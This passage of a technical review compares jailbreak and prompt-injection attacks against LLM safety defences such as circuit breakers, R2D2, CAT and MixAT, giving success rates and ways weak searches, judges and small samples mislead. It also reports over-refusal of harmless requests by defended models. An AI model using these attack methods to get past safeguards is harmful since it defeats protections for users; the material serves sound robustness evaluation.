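Most tokens lie close to this average, so the penalty keeps the vectors in the same region. The method rounds the vectors once, at the end. The table gives success rates in percent on 200 harmful requests per model. The first column shows results for the embedding attack from *Soft Prompt Threats*, with its vectors rounded in the same way. All methods ran for 250 steps.

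| Model | Plain embedding attack, rounded | Regularised relaxation, rounded | Projected gradient descent | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 31.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14 | 48 | 18.5 | 21 |
| Falcon 7B | 13 | 45.5 | 19 | 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 60.5 | 38.5 | 45 |
| MPT 7B | 17 | 42 | 22.5 | 42 |

In its original test, the plain attack succeeded on nearly every request to Vicuna before rounding, though that test counted successes much more leniently. The penalty explains only part of the improvement after rounding. In a separate experiment, the method's success rate on Llama 2 was 26.5% without the penalty and 34.5% with a strong one. The penalty mattered more on Vicuna, where it raised the rate from 17.5% to 36%. Other changes, such as a different optimiser and a decaying step size, presumably explain the rest of the improvement.

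Jacob Chacko and colleagues found that projected gradient descent did worse than GCG on all five models in their test, although Geisler and colleagues had found it slightly better. Chacko's team had to write their own version of the method, and they gave every attack the same number of steps. In Geisler's test, projected gradient descent took about 94 steps in the time GCG needed for one. An attack's apparent strength therefore depends on whether testers give each method the same number of steps or the same running time.

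A low loss before rounding isn't always worth preserving. In examples from Jacob Chacko and colleagues, the unrounded vectors produced the intended opening followed by repeated fragments, while the rounded tokens produced a coherent harmful answer.

Later methods also check the rounded text. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply the token weights at each step instead of adding to them, so the weights stay positive. They prove that the basic form of this search converges for sufficiently smooth models, but the proof covers only the token mixture, not the rounded text. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) samples the model's answers to the rounded text at every step, so the search no longer depends on one fixed opening for the answer.

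### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest demonstration that published defences had faced weak searches. It retested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. The new attacks adapted to each defence and used far more computation, and most had success rates over 90%.

Eight of the defences address prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email. Seven of them can protect any model. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of AgentDojo's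 fixed attack and an automatic search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 |
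| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence. A developer who tested only that way would have given every row in the table a perfect score, including the first. The table also doesn't show how the filters affect ordinary tasks. With PIGuard or Protect AI in place, Gemini completed 39% of them instead of 74%.

The eighth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a Llama model trained to ignore injections. Its developers reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. For the other four defences, Nasr and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts. This method succeeded on every test of circuit breakers and of StruQ, another model trained against injections, and on 98% of requests to RPO, a protective prompt. Data Sentinel, a detector,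 had missed almost no injections in its original tests, but the attacker evaded it and redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy.

People were the most successful attackers. In a public competition with over 500 entrants, participants found at least one successful injection against each of 29 combinations of model and defence. The automatic search succeeded against 69% of them, using up to 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans, because it treats all of them as one attacker and includes only a single run of the search. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

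Gradient-guided search succeeded in 96% of cases in its one trial, against RPO, but Nasr and colleagues consider current versions unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on the text. They chose a method for each defence instead of trying every method on each, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Knowing the defence clearly helped, as the attack on Llama 3.3 70B protected by MELON succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and 95% with it.

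These attacks supplied only text, so the large increases over the original figures did not depend on embedding vectors that no text can produce. Better algorithms can also raise success rates at a fixed budget. In *Claudini*, the best earlier gradient-guided method made the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign output a chosen word on 82% of 50 test inputs, and an algorithm written by an AI agent did so on all 50.

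### Two differences in one number

For the same requests and a judge that makes no mistakes, the gap between the two attacks has three parts:

embedding ASR − text ASR = (true embedding vulnerability − true text vulnerability) + text solutions missed − embedding solutions missed

Each of the last two terms is the share of requests for which a solution exists but the search missed it. Only the bracket describes the model. By the containment argument, it can't be negative when both attacks control the same positions, but its size is unknown. A weak embedding search increases the last term and makes the gap look too small, as happened with the first embedding attack on circuit breakers.

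Further text attacks can lower the upper limit on the real difference between embedding and text vulnerability. True embedding vulnerability can't exceed 100%, and true text vulnerability is at least the share of requests that some text attack has broken. Suppose an embedding attack breaks 95% of requests and a text attack breaks 10%. If further text attacks raise the text total to 60%, then at least 50 points of the original gap came from text solutions the first attack missed, and the real difference is at most 40 points.

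Trying a second text attack can greatly reduce the largest possible gap between text and embedding attacks. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran GCG for ten steps against Qwen3 4B, and it succeeded on 36% of HarmBench requests. That run tried 1,280 candidate suffixes, while a standard GCG run tries 256,000. An embedding attack that succeeded on every request would have beaten it by 64 points. But PAIR succeeded on 98% with ten queries, so text attacks in general fall short of a perfect attack by at most two points on this model. Suffixes alone might fall further short, since PAIR can rewrite the whole prompt.

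Small attack budgets can also exaggerate how much a defence helps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a retrieval model, which scores how well a text fits a query, before and after adversarial training. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more when the search was small than when it could try 16 times as many candidates. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the success rate against the computation used. If the curve is still rising at the end, the budget is limiting the attack.

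A flat curve is harder to interpret. The automatic search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet people broke all 29 combinations. A flat curve is better evidence of robustness when several unrelated searches produce one and each search has passed a test that has a known solution. Testers could build such a test for a current chatbot by writing a working vector into its embedding table, as Zhang and colleagues did, and checking whether the text attack finds the altered token.

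## Why did the verdict on circuit breakers change?

For a few weeks in the summer of 2024, circuit breakers seemed to defend against both token-space and embedding-space attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reported that an embedding attack succeeded on only 15.7% of requests to their version of Mistral 7B and 9.6% to their version of Llama 3 8B. In July, a modified embedding attack succeeded on every request to both models. The verdict changed because the new evaluation used a different search and a different way of counting successes on the same models.

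### Training without an attack

R2D2 and CAT compute attacks during training and teach the model to refuse the attacked requests. Circuit breakers are trained without computing attacks. The training changes the model's activations on harmful text so that the model can no longer use them to continue that text.

At each step, the trainer gives the same harmful text to a frozen copy of the original model and to the model in training, and compares their activations at layers 10 and 20:

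rerouting loss = max(0, cosine between the original model's activations and the new model's)

The two models start out identical, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. The loss reaches zero when the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones, and the maximum removes any reward for pushing them further. A second loss, the retain loss, protects the model's other abilities. It is the distance between the two models' activations on harmless conversations and, for Llama 3, on examples of refusals. The balance shifts over the T steps of training:

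total loss at step t = α · (1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α · (t/2T) · retain loss

Training therefore begins with the rerouting loss alone and ends with the rerouting and retain losses weighted equally. Its 150 steps take 20 minutes on one A100, whereas R2D2 takes 128 A100-hours.

An uncensored language model wrote the harmful requests and answers, and Zou and colleagues removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's. In Llama 3, a harmful request tends to trigger a refusal instead of the activations that training is meant to alter, so the training set includes harmful answers without the requests that led to them.

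### Why any attack was supposed to fail

Adversarial training has to anticipate what an attacker will do, and R2D2 is weak against PAIR because its training didn't anticipate that kind of attack. Zou and colleagues argued that circuit breakers avoid this problem because a model has to represent harmful content internally in order to write it, however the attacker phrases the request. If training disables that representation, how the attacker reached it shouldn't matter, so they call the method attack-agnostic.

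Their measurements show the mechanism working on ordinary text. When they wrote the opening of a harmful answer into Llama 3's reply, the activations at layers 10 and 20 diverged from the original model's before the model had produced any tokens of its own. Activations at layer 5, below the altered layers, hardly changed. In an example with Mistral, where they had disguised a key word, the model began a harmful answer and then produced meaningless text.

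The argument holds only if training covered every internal state from which the model can write a harmful answer. But training used only states that ordinary text produces. An attacker who optimises against the finished model can look for an input that leads to a harmful answer through states that training did not cover.

The protection doesn't depend on training against a particular attack, but an experiment in the same paper suggests that it does depend on which harmful content the training set contains. Zou and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3 on each of six categories of harm and averaged the success rates of six attacks. The version trained only on cybercrime gave harmful answers to 4.4% of cybercrime requests but 80.1% of misinformation requests. The version trained on a broad category of harmful content gave harmful answers to at most 20.6% of requests in any category.

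### The original comparison with R2D2

The paper's main table compares circuit breakers with R2D2, the token-trained defence built on Mistral 7B. These are some of the table's success rates, in percent.

| Attack on Mistral 7B | No added defence | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
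| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Hidden-layer activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |

The ranking of the defences changes with the attack. R2D2 is slightly ahead under GCG, but circuit breakers are far ahead under the embedding attack and under the attack that adds a direction linked to harmful output to the hidden layers. A developer who tested only with GCG would therefore have chosen R2D2.

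R2D2's narrow lead under GCG probably reflects its training on GCG suffixes. It even answered more harmful requests without an attack than with one of those suffixes. The table doesn't show that R2D2 resists text attacks better in general, because PAIR also uses text and broke R2D2 more than twice as often as it broke circuit breakers. The two defences also started from different versions of Mistral, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of their training methods.

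Zou and colleagues also tested adversarial images, which amount to a restricted embedding attack. They put circuit breakers into LLaVA-NeXT, a model that accepts both images and text, and collected 133 harmful requests that each refer to an image. For each request, they ran 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent on the image to make the model start its reply by complying, changing each colour value by at most 32 on a scale of 255. Based on human labels of the replies, the attack succeeded on 91.0% of requests to the original model and 14.3% with circuit breakers. Without the attack, a written instruction to avoid harmful answers cut compliance from 77.4% to 12.0%, but under attack the rate with that instruction was 96.2%.

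Defences for image classifiers had rarely withstood projected gradient descent without losing much accuracy, whereas this model kept its scores on ordinary image tasks. But like the embedding result, this result depended on how well a single search worked.

### The July re-evaluation

Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler, who had both worked on earlier continuous attacks, retested the two published circuit-breaker models in July 2024. They found that the original embedding attack was very sensitive to its step size. They replaced its optimiser with one that uses only the sign of the gradient, started the search from a different point, and gave the model more than one chance to answer. They did no further tuning.

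| Model with circuit breakers | Original attack | New optimiser and starting point | Harmful answer in any of 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.7 | 57.2 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.6 | 51.7 | 100 |

The better search accounts for about 42 points on each model, so the original attack missed embedding solutions for a large share of requests.

The remaining 43 to 48 points came from counting a request as broken if any of 20 responses was harmful. Extra tries can raise the rate a great deal even if the attack is no better. If every response had the same independent chance of being harmful, the original rates of 15.7% and 9.6% would rise to 97% and 87% over 20 tries, so even the weak attack might have come close to a perfect score under the same counting rule. But real requests differ in difficulty, and more tries would not help with any that never produced a harmful answer. A true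 rate of 100% therefore still shows that the attack could get a harmful answer to every request in the set.

Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 responses succeeds is reasonable for this attacker, who has a copy of the model and can generate answers until one is useful. But the original table gave each attack a single response, so the 100% isn't comparable with its other figures. The 57.2% and 51.7% are fairer to compare with them.

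### Judge errors and hand checks

Counting a request as broken if any of 20 responses is judged harmful also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, as Best-of-N does. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a request that produces only harmless responses still has an 18% chance of counting as broken. If the judge wrongly flags 5%, the chance is 64%.

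Circuit breakers make such mistakes more likely, because a defended model may start a harmful answer and then drift into nonsense. When an outside researcher ran the original attack on 50 requests to the defended Llama 3, the automatic judge rated 50% of the attacks successful, compared with the published 9.6%. The researcher later traced the difference to a manual check of the judge's verdicts, which Zou and colleagues had done and the rerun had left out.

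That check establishes whether the answers collected by the original attack were harmful. It can't reveal harmful answers that a better search would have found, so it doesn't address the weakness that Schwinn and Geisler exposed. For the any-of-20 figure, a person needs to find only one truly harmful answer per request, so the judge's false alarms on the other 19 don't matter. The single-response rates are more vulnerable to false alarms, because checking one answer per request gives little evidence of how often the rest are harmful.

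Judging errors probably don't explain most of the increase in attack success on Mistral. In a small replication, *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, Nafis ran both attacks with the HarmBench judge and got success rates of 18.3% with the original and 52.8% with the stronger version. Hand checks found the judge wrong on 3 of 50 cases for the original attack and 40 of 250 for the stronger one. Even if all 40 errors were failed attacks counted as successes, and the rest of the sample had the same error rate, the stronger attack would still have succeeded in about 37% of cases, twice the original rate.

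Nafis lists 20 responses per prompt for the stronger attack but doesn't make clear how they were used to calculate the 52.8%. If the figure is an average over responses, it is close to Schwinn and Geisler's 57.2%. But if one harmful response was enough to count the attack on a prompt as a success, the replication fell far short of their 100%.

### A test that every model fails

Schwinn and Geisler's attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. At that strength, every model gets the same score, so the test can't rank them. Earlier unconstrained attacks had come close to 100% on other models.

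Despite the 100% figure, circuit breakers apparently still made an embedding attack less reliable. Under the original, weaker attack, undefended Llama 3 failed on 80.4% of requests and undefended Mistral on 92.1%. With circuit breakers, both models failed less often than that under the stronger attack, as long as each request got a single response. However, these figures come from different experiments and may not have had the same hand checks.

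The new figures also don't justify restoring R2D2's place in the ranking. Its 46.3% is lower than the 57.2% for Mistral with circuit breakers, but R2D2 faced the weaker attack. A fair comparison would run the stronger attack on both models, with a limit on steps or responses strict enough that any difference between them could show.

Before the re-evaluation, one of the original authors wrote in an online discussion that the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week and had never claimed to have ended jailbreaks for good. The later version that Zou and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024 keeps the 15.7% and 9.6% figures, along with a note calling the embedding attack an unrealistically strong threat model for language models. That is a fair objection to treating the attack as typical of a chatbot's users. But the paper also presents success against embedding attacks as evidence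 about worst-case attackers, and the re-evaluation removes that evidence.

### Other targets and more refusals

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, looked for weaknesses that a text attacker could use. The original GCG, prefilling and embedding tests had all used agreeable openings such as "Sure, here is". Thompson and Sklar tried other targets for a text attack on one harmful request. The first three failed, but the fourth, which skipped the agreeable opening and began with the first step of an answer, worked.

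They called this a moderate vulnerability. A critic replied that they had chosen the target phrase using the same single request for which they reported the result, and that a developer could easily train against such openings. One request is enough to show that the low GCG score depended partly on the target phrase, but not how often a new phrase would work.

Thompson and Sklar's other attack did better. It chooses the text of a prompt so that the model's internal activations resemble those of a copy trained to comply. The defended model receives only text, so this is a text attack, although finding the text requires access to the weights. They report that the attack broke the circuit-breaker model easily, even when the prompt had to read fluently.

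Thompson and Sklar also found a rise in over-refusal that the original tests had largely missed. Zou and colleagues had measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral, while R2D2 refused 10.6%. Thompson and Sklar used prompts from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) that sound harmful but are not. On these, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%.

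Nafis found much the same on 500 OR-Bench prompts. The share answered fell from 96.8% to 53.6% on Llama 3 and from 99.4% to 44.8% on Mistral. (The chart labels these values as refusal rates, but they fit the accompanying text only if they are the shares answered.)

WildChat and OR-Bench measure different things. Many of the responses counted as refusals on WildChat concern copyright or ask for clarification. OR-Bench concentrates on requests close to the line between harmful and harmless, where a safety defence is most likely to change what a model refuses. Claude 3 Opus refused about 20% of WildChat requests, more than the circuit-breaker model did, but only 9% of the OR-Bench sample.

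The circuit-breaker model seems to react strongly to alarming words. It refused to help a person with Covid who could barely breathe get treatment "without breaking the law". But it also refused harmful requests in French and a question about how to put one's boss "to sleep forever", so alarming words can't be the whole explanation. One likely cause is that the rerouting loss acts on the user's text as well as the answer, so a request that only resembles a harmful one may trigger the rerouting before the model begins to reply.

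Part of the improvement under text attacks may therefore have come from the model refusing more borderline requests, rather than from it better resisting attempts to get answers to clearly harmful ones. Some readers of the post thought refusing suspicious-sounding requests was an acceptable tradeoff.

### What happened under text attacks

The July re-evaluation attacked only embeddings, so it did not overturn the original results for text attacks. Schwinn and Geisler noted that their findings might not transfer directly to the attackers chatbots face. GCG had succeeded on 2.5% of requests to Llama 3 with circuit breakers, compared with 44.5% without them, and an unconstrained embedding attack could not show whether the 2.5% figure was too low.

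Later text attacks succeeded more often against circuit breakers. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports a 2% success rate for ordinary GCG against the same defended model on 200 HarmBench requests, in line with the original result. When the search instead rewarded harmful answers of any form, the rate rose to 23%, and it reached 50% on a subset of the requests. The replies often began to stutter towards the end, so some of these successes may be less useful to an attacker than the judge's verdict implies. Both tests used the same defended model and a 20-token suffix but differed in the goal of the search, which supports the suspicion that Thompson and Sklar had raised with a single example.

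Circuit breakers are also weak against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, which Zou and colleagues had not claimed to stop. One such attack, *Crescendo*, begins with harmless questions and gradually leads up to the harmful one. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested an automated version that tried ten harmful objectives 20 times each. Judging models rated 54.2% of attempts on the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 as successful, slightly fewer than on the original Llama 3. Their ratings didn't always match the researchers' own judgements of what counted as a jailbreak, so the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand and confirmed that they worked.

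The clearest evidence is from October 2025, when a text attack by Nasr and colleagues reached a perfect score against circuit breakers. They checked their successes by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring. Their result established that an attacker with enough computation can break the defence through the prompt, which the embedding result couldn't establish.

The embedding attack had reached the same score 15 months earlier, but that was weak evidence that the text results would be overturned. It also scored 100% on the three models without circuit breakers, and would have done so whether or not the text results held up. The failure of the original embedding test was more informative because it showed that at least one search in the paper had been too weak, which gave testers a reason to recheck the text attacks in the same table.

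## Which defence ranks best under which attack?

The original circuit-breaker table contained one reversal, in which R2D2 did slightly better than the circuit-breaker model under GCG but far worse under the embedding attack. However, that embedding search was weak, and the table used only one judge. Later comparisons use better searches and test more defences, but most use only text attacks, so few results show how the same models compare in both token space and embedding space.

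### The same models in both spaces

The fullest comparison comes from Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They attacked the original Llama 3 8B and four defended versions, all of which rely on changing the model's hidden activations. One version uses circuit breakers. Another uses RepBend, which pushes the activations on harmful text ever further from the original ones and makes them resemble one another. The other two use the paper's own method, the triplet loss, which compares distances instead of maximising them. Write h for the original model's activation on a text, h′ for the new model's, c for the average of the new activations on harmful texts, and d for a distance:

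on harmful text: loss = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

on harmless text: loss = max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, c) + m′)

The first loss reaches zero once a harmful text's activation is closer to the common point c than to its old position, by a margin m. The second loss keeps a harmless text's activation near its old position and away from c. The second triplet version adds a form of latent adversarial training, in which a small attack module at a random hidden layer supplies 30% of the harmful activations.

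The text attacks were GCG and its REINFORCE variant, which rewards any harmful answer instead of one fixed opening. The embedding attack ran with six settings on 41 requests, and the most harmful of the six results counted. The HarmBench judge gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict, while the StrongREJECT judge gives it a harm score from 0 to 1, with a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table shows success rates in percent, with HarmBench first and StrongREJECT second.

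| Llama 3 8B | GCG | REINFORCE variant | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3 / 18.8 | 52.5 / 40.0 | 100 / 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9 / 1.4 | 13.8 / 3.8 | 90.2 / 29.3 |
| RepBend | 2.9 / 0 | 11.3 / 6.3 | 73.2 / 39.0 |
| Triplet | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 65.9 / 12.2 |
| Triplet with latent attacks | 0 / 0 | 3.8 / 2.5 | 75.6 / 4.9 |

The defences rank in broadly the same order under token-space and embedding-space attacks. The two triplet versions do at least as well as the two older defences in every column, except that RepBend does slightly better than one triplet version under the embedding attack when scored with the HarmBench judge.

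The order of circuit breakers and RepBend depends more on the judge than on the space. Under both the REINFORCE variant and the embedding attack, the HarmBench judge favours RepBend and StrongREJECT favours circuit breakers. With either judge held fixed, moving from that text attack to the embedding attack leaves their order unchanged. GCG hardly separates them: StrongREJECT found one success against circuit breakers and none against RepBend. (The GCG percentages for the defended models fit a total of 70 requests, not the 80 that the paper states.)

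Simko and colleagues attribute the gap between the judges to answers that begin by complying and then turn into nonsense, which the HarmBench judge tends to count as harmful. The choice of judge also affects how models with no added defence rank. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven language models. Llama 3.1 8B appeared the most vulnerable under a rule-based judge, but Mistral 7B did under a judge that assessed the content of the answers.

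The settings of the embedding attack affect the ranking as much as the choice of judge does. The six settings differed in learning rate, starting text and stopping rule. As judged by StrongREJECT, one setting broke RepBend on about 20% of requests and circuit breakers on 2%, while another broke RepBend on 2% and circuit breakers on 12%. A tester who used only one of these two settings would have reported a clear winner, which would have been circuit breakers under the first and RepBend under the second.

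Combining the settings reduces this problem. At least one of the six settings broke RepBend on 16 of the 41 requests, while the best single setting broke it on only eight. For circuit breakers the figures are 12 and five. The combined results differ by only four requests, which gives little reason to prefer either defence. Ordinary usefulness is a better reason to prefer circuit breakers, because RepBend lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 75% to 49%, while circuit breakers left it unchanged.

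No single model achieved both of the paper's headline results. The introduction reports that, relative to circuit breakers, attack success fell from 29% to 5% under embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% under the REINFORCE variant. The 5% is for the version with latent attacks, scored by the StrongREJECT judge, while the 0% is for the plain triplet version and is compared with a 14% from the HarmBench judge. This suggests a trade-off between the two spaces, but a small one, since the versions differ by three requests out of 41 in one test and two or three out of 80 in the other.

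A larger reversal appears in work on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of making it refuse. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and measured how well attacks restored its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The study used five text attacks and six "tampering" attacks, which change the embeddings, hidden activations or weights.

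Gradient Difference did best under text attacks, with accuracy of at most 27%, but came seventh of eight under tampering, at 67%. RMU came sixth under text attacks and second under tampering. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.15, so a method's rank under one barely predicts its rank under the other. This reversal can't be attributed to embedding attacks, because the tampering score is the worst result from six attacks, some of which retrain the model on a few examples, and retraining was especially effective. Gradient Difference and TAR, which did best under tampering, are also of little practical use because both left the model barely able to write fluently.

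Che and colleagues also attacked nine versions of Llama 3 8B that other groups had released, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. The defences included circuit breakers and, in two models, latent training. The researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of text attacks, but considered nine models too few for a firm conclusion.

### Text attacks disagree with one another

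A ranking can change just as much between two text attacks. *MIXAT* compares defences on Zephyr 7B using only text attacks and the first 40 HarmBench requests that do not concern copyright. In the table, "any attack" is the worst-case rate, which also covers AutoDAN and the plain request. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests from the XSTest test set that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

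| Zephyr 7B | GCG | PAIR | TAP | PAP | Human jailbreaks | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85 | 97.5 | 85 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 7.5 | 15 | 65 | 45 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT, released weights | 5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 40 | 5 | 70 | 50.8 |
| Rewordings only | 55 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 10 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
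| MixAT | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

R2D2, which is trained against token-space attacks, resists GCG, PAIR and TAP better than CAT, which is trained against embedding-space attacks, but CAT is better at resisting PAP and human jailbreaks. PAIR and PAP both use a language model to reword the request in ordinary prose, yet the defences rank differently under each, so whether an attack uses a suffix or a readable prompt doesn't predict which defence will do better.

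R2D2 and the model trained only on rewordings are both token-trained, and each does best against the attack it trained on. R2D2, which trained on GCG suffixes, had an attack success rate of 0% under GCG and 65% under PAP. Training on PAP's rewordings instead gave 2.5% under PAP and 55% under GCG. Both defences still fail on 77.5% of requests when the attacker may choose among all the attacks. On Llama 3 8B, training on rewordings didn't help against GCG, which succeeded on 52.5% of requests with the training and 47.5% without it.

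### Combining rewordings and embedding shifts

MixAT tries to cover both weaknesses by moving the centre of the embedding attack. CAT shifts the embeddings of the plain request. In MixAT, the trainer first rewords the request with one of PAP's 40 persuasion strategies, and then shifts the embeddings of the rewording. With R(x) for the rewordings of x and ε for the radius, the allowed inputs are

MixAT: all r + δ, with r in R(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

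The parameter α, one half by default, sets the share of training batches in which the shift starts from a rewording rather than from the plain request. The rewordings cost less than a dollar in total. Training Zephyr this way costs about $11 by the paper's estimate, compared with about $20 for CAT, because it takes 300 steps instead of 760.

MixAT's results could come simply from training on two kinds of attack. DualAT tests this by training on both kinds without combining them in the same example. A share α of its batches contains reworded requests with no embedding shift, and the rest contain the original requests with embedding shifts.

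DualAT: all r in R(x), and all x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At α = 0, DualAT and MixAT both amount to a short version of CAT. At α = 1, DualAT trains only on rewordings, while MixAT shifts every rewording. The table gives the worst-case rate on Zephyr in percent.

| Share α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixAT | 75 | 22.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| DualAT | 75 | 47.5 | 65 | 22.5 | 15 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

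Training on both kinds of attack helps even when they are kept separate, since DualAT falls as low as 15%. But MixAT does better at nearly every mixture and is much less sensitive to the choice of mixture. The comparison at α = 1 is the most informative, because both models trained on rewordings but only MixAT added embedding shifts. GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time with the shifts and 55% without them, while human jailbreaks succeeded 10% of the time with them and 57.5% without. The two models answered almost the same share of harmless requests, 93.6% and 94%, so the improvement did not come from refusing more.

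The paper's explanation is that shifted rewordings cover more of the space of possible attacks. In one example, a harmful request that was both reworded and shifted was less similar to the original and closer to GCG prompts than with either change alone. This illustrates the explanation, but a single request is too little evidence to establish it. A ball around a rewording still contains no 20-token suffix, so the protection against GCG must come from generalisation, as with CAT.

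MixAT is still weakest against GCG. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests to the model trained with MixAT, compared with 7.5% for CAT. MixAT did much better than CAT under PAIR, which succeeded on 2.5% of requests with MixAT and 70% with CAT. Adding GCG suffixes to 10% of the training examples cut GCG's success rate against MixAT on Llama 3 to 2.5%, and the worst-case rate from 25% to 15%. On Zephyr, adding them lengthened training from about two hours to 16 on one H200 GPU.

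MixAT's lead in worst-case rate also holds on larger models. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, MixAT's rate was 7.5%, compared with 82.5% for CAT. Mistral 7B was harder to protect, with rates of 52.5% for MixAT and 95% for CAT. Usefulness varied a good deal, and on Llama 3 MixAT answered only 40% of the harmless requests that sounded risky.

### How much can 40 requests show?

Five successes on 40 requests give a rate of 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 27%. With 240 requests and the same observed rate, the interval would be about 9% to 17%.

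Comparing two defences on the same requests is somewhat easier, because only the requests that break one defence and not the other affect their ranking. If the defences were equally good, each such request would be equally likely to break either one. Under GCG, R2D2 failed on none of the 40 requests and CAT failed on two. Two such requests would both break the same defence half the time by chance, so this is no evidence that R2D2 is better. Under PAP, R2D2 failed on 26 requests and CAT on 16. That difference could be nearly conclusive or easily due to chance, depending on how many requests broke both defences, which the paper doesn't report.

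The gap between PAIR's counts, three for R2D2 and 17 for CAT, looks reliable by this calculation, but the calculation allows only for the choice of requests, and the attack itself is random. *MIXAT* reports three runs of PAIR against the same CAT weights, with success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. The third rate is below R2D2's 7.5%, so using that run would have reversed the ranking. CAT's worst-case rate also varied, at 70%, 40% and 55% in the same three runs. The results for the undefended model and for MixAT varied much less. Chance has little effect on the success rate when a model fails almost always or almost never, but a moderately robust model may fail under a strong run and withstand a weak one.

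Another group's test of the same weights shows similar variation. Zhang and colleagues measured a 15% attack success rate under GCG for the released CAT version of Zephyr, while *MIXAT* reports 5%. Both tests used 40 HarmBench requests, so these rates represent six successes and two. Small improvements are just as uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues added their reweighting method WARDEN to MixAT on Zephyr, the average rate over four tests fell from 1.25% to zero, a difference of two successes in 160 attempts.

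Changing the requests can also reverse how defences rank. A second test in the MixAT paper used 40 harmful requests from XSTest, which also contains harmless ones. Success rates are in percent.

| Zephyr 7B | PAIR, HarmBench | PAIR, XSTest | TAP, HarmBench | TAP, XSTest | PAP, HarmBench | PAP, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 15 | 62.5 | 65 | 55 |
| CAT, released weights | 42.5 | 0 | 42.5 | 22.5 | 40 | 25 |

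On the second set, CAT ranks best under all three attacks. Part of its improvement under PAIR may be luck, given how much its reruns varied. But PAIR's success rate against R2D2 rose from 7.5% to 87.5%, far more than any change between those reruns, so R2D2's good result under PAIR seems to hold only for requests like those in HarmBench. Even there, it conflicts with the earlier test by Xhonneux and colleagues, in which PAIR broke R2D2 on 60% of requests and CAT on few or none. The evidence doesn't show that either defence is generally better against PAIR.

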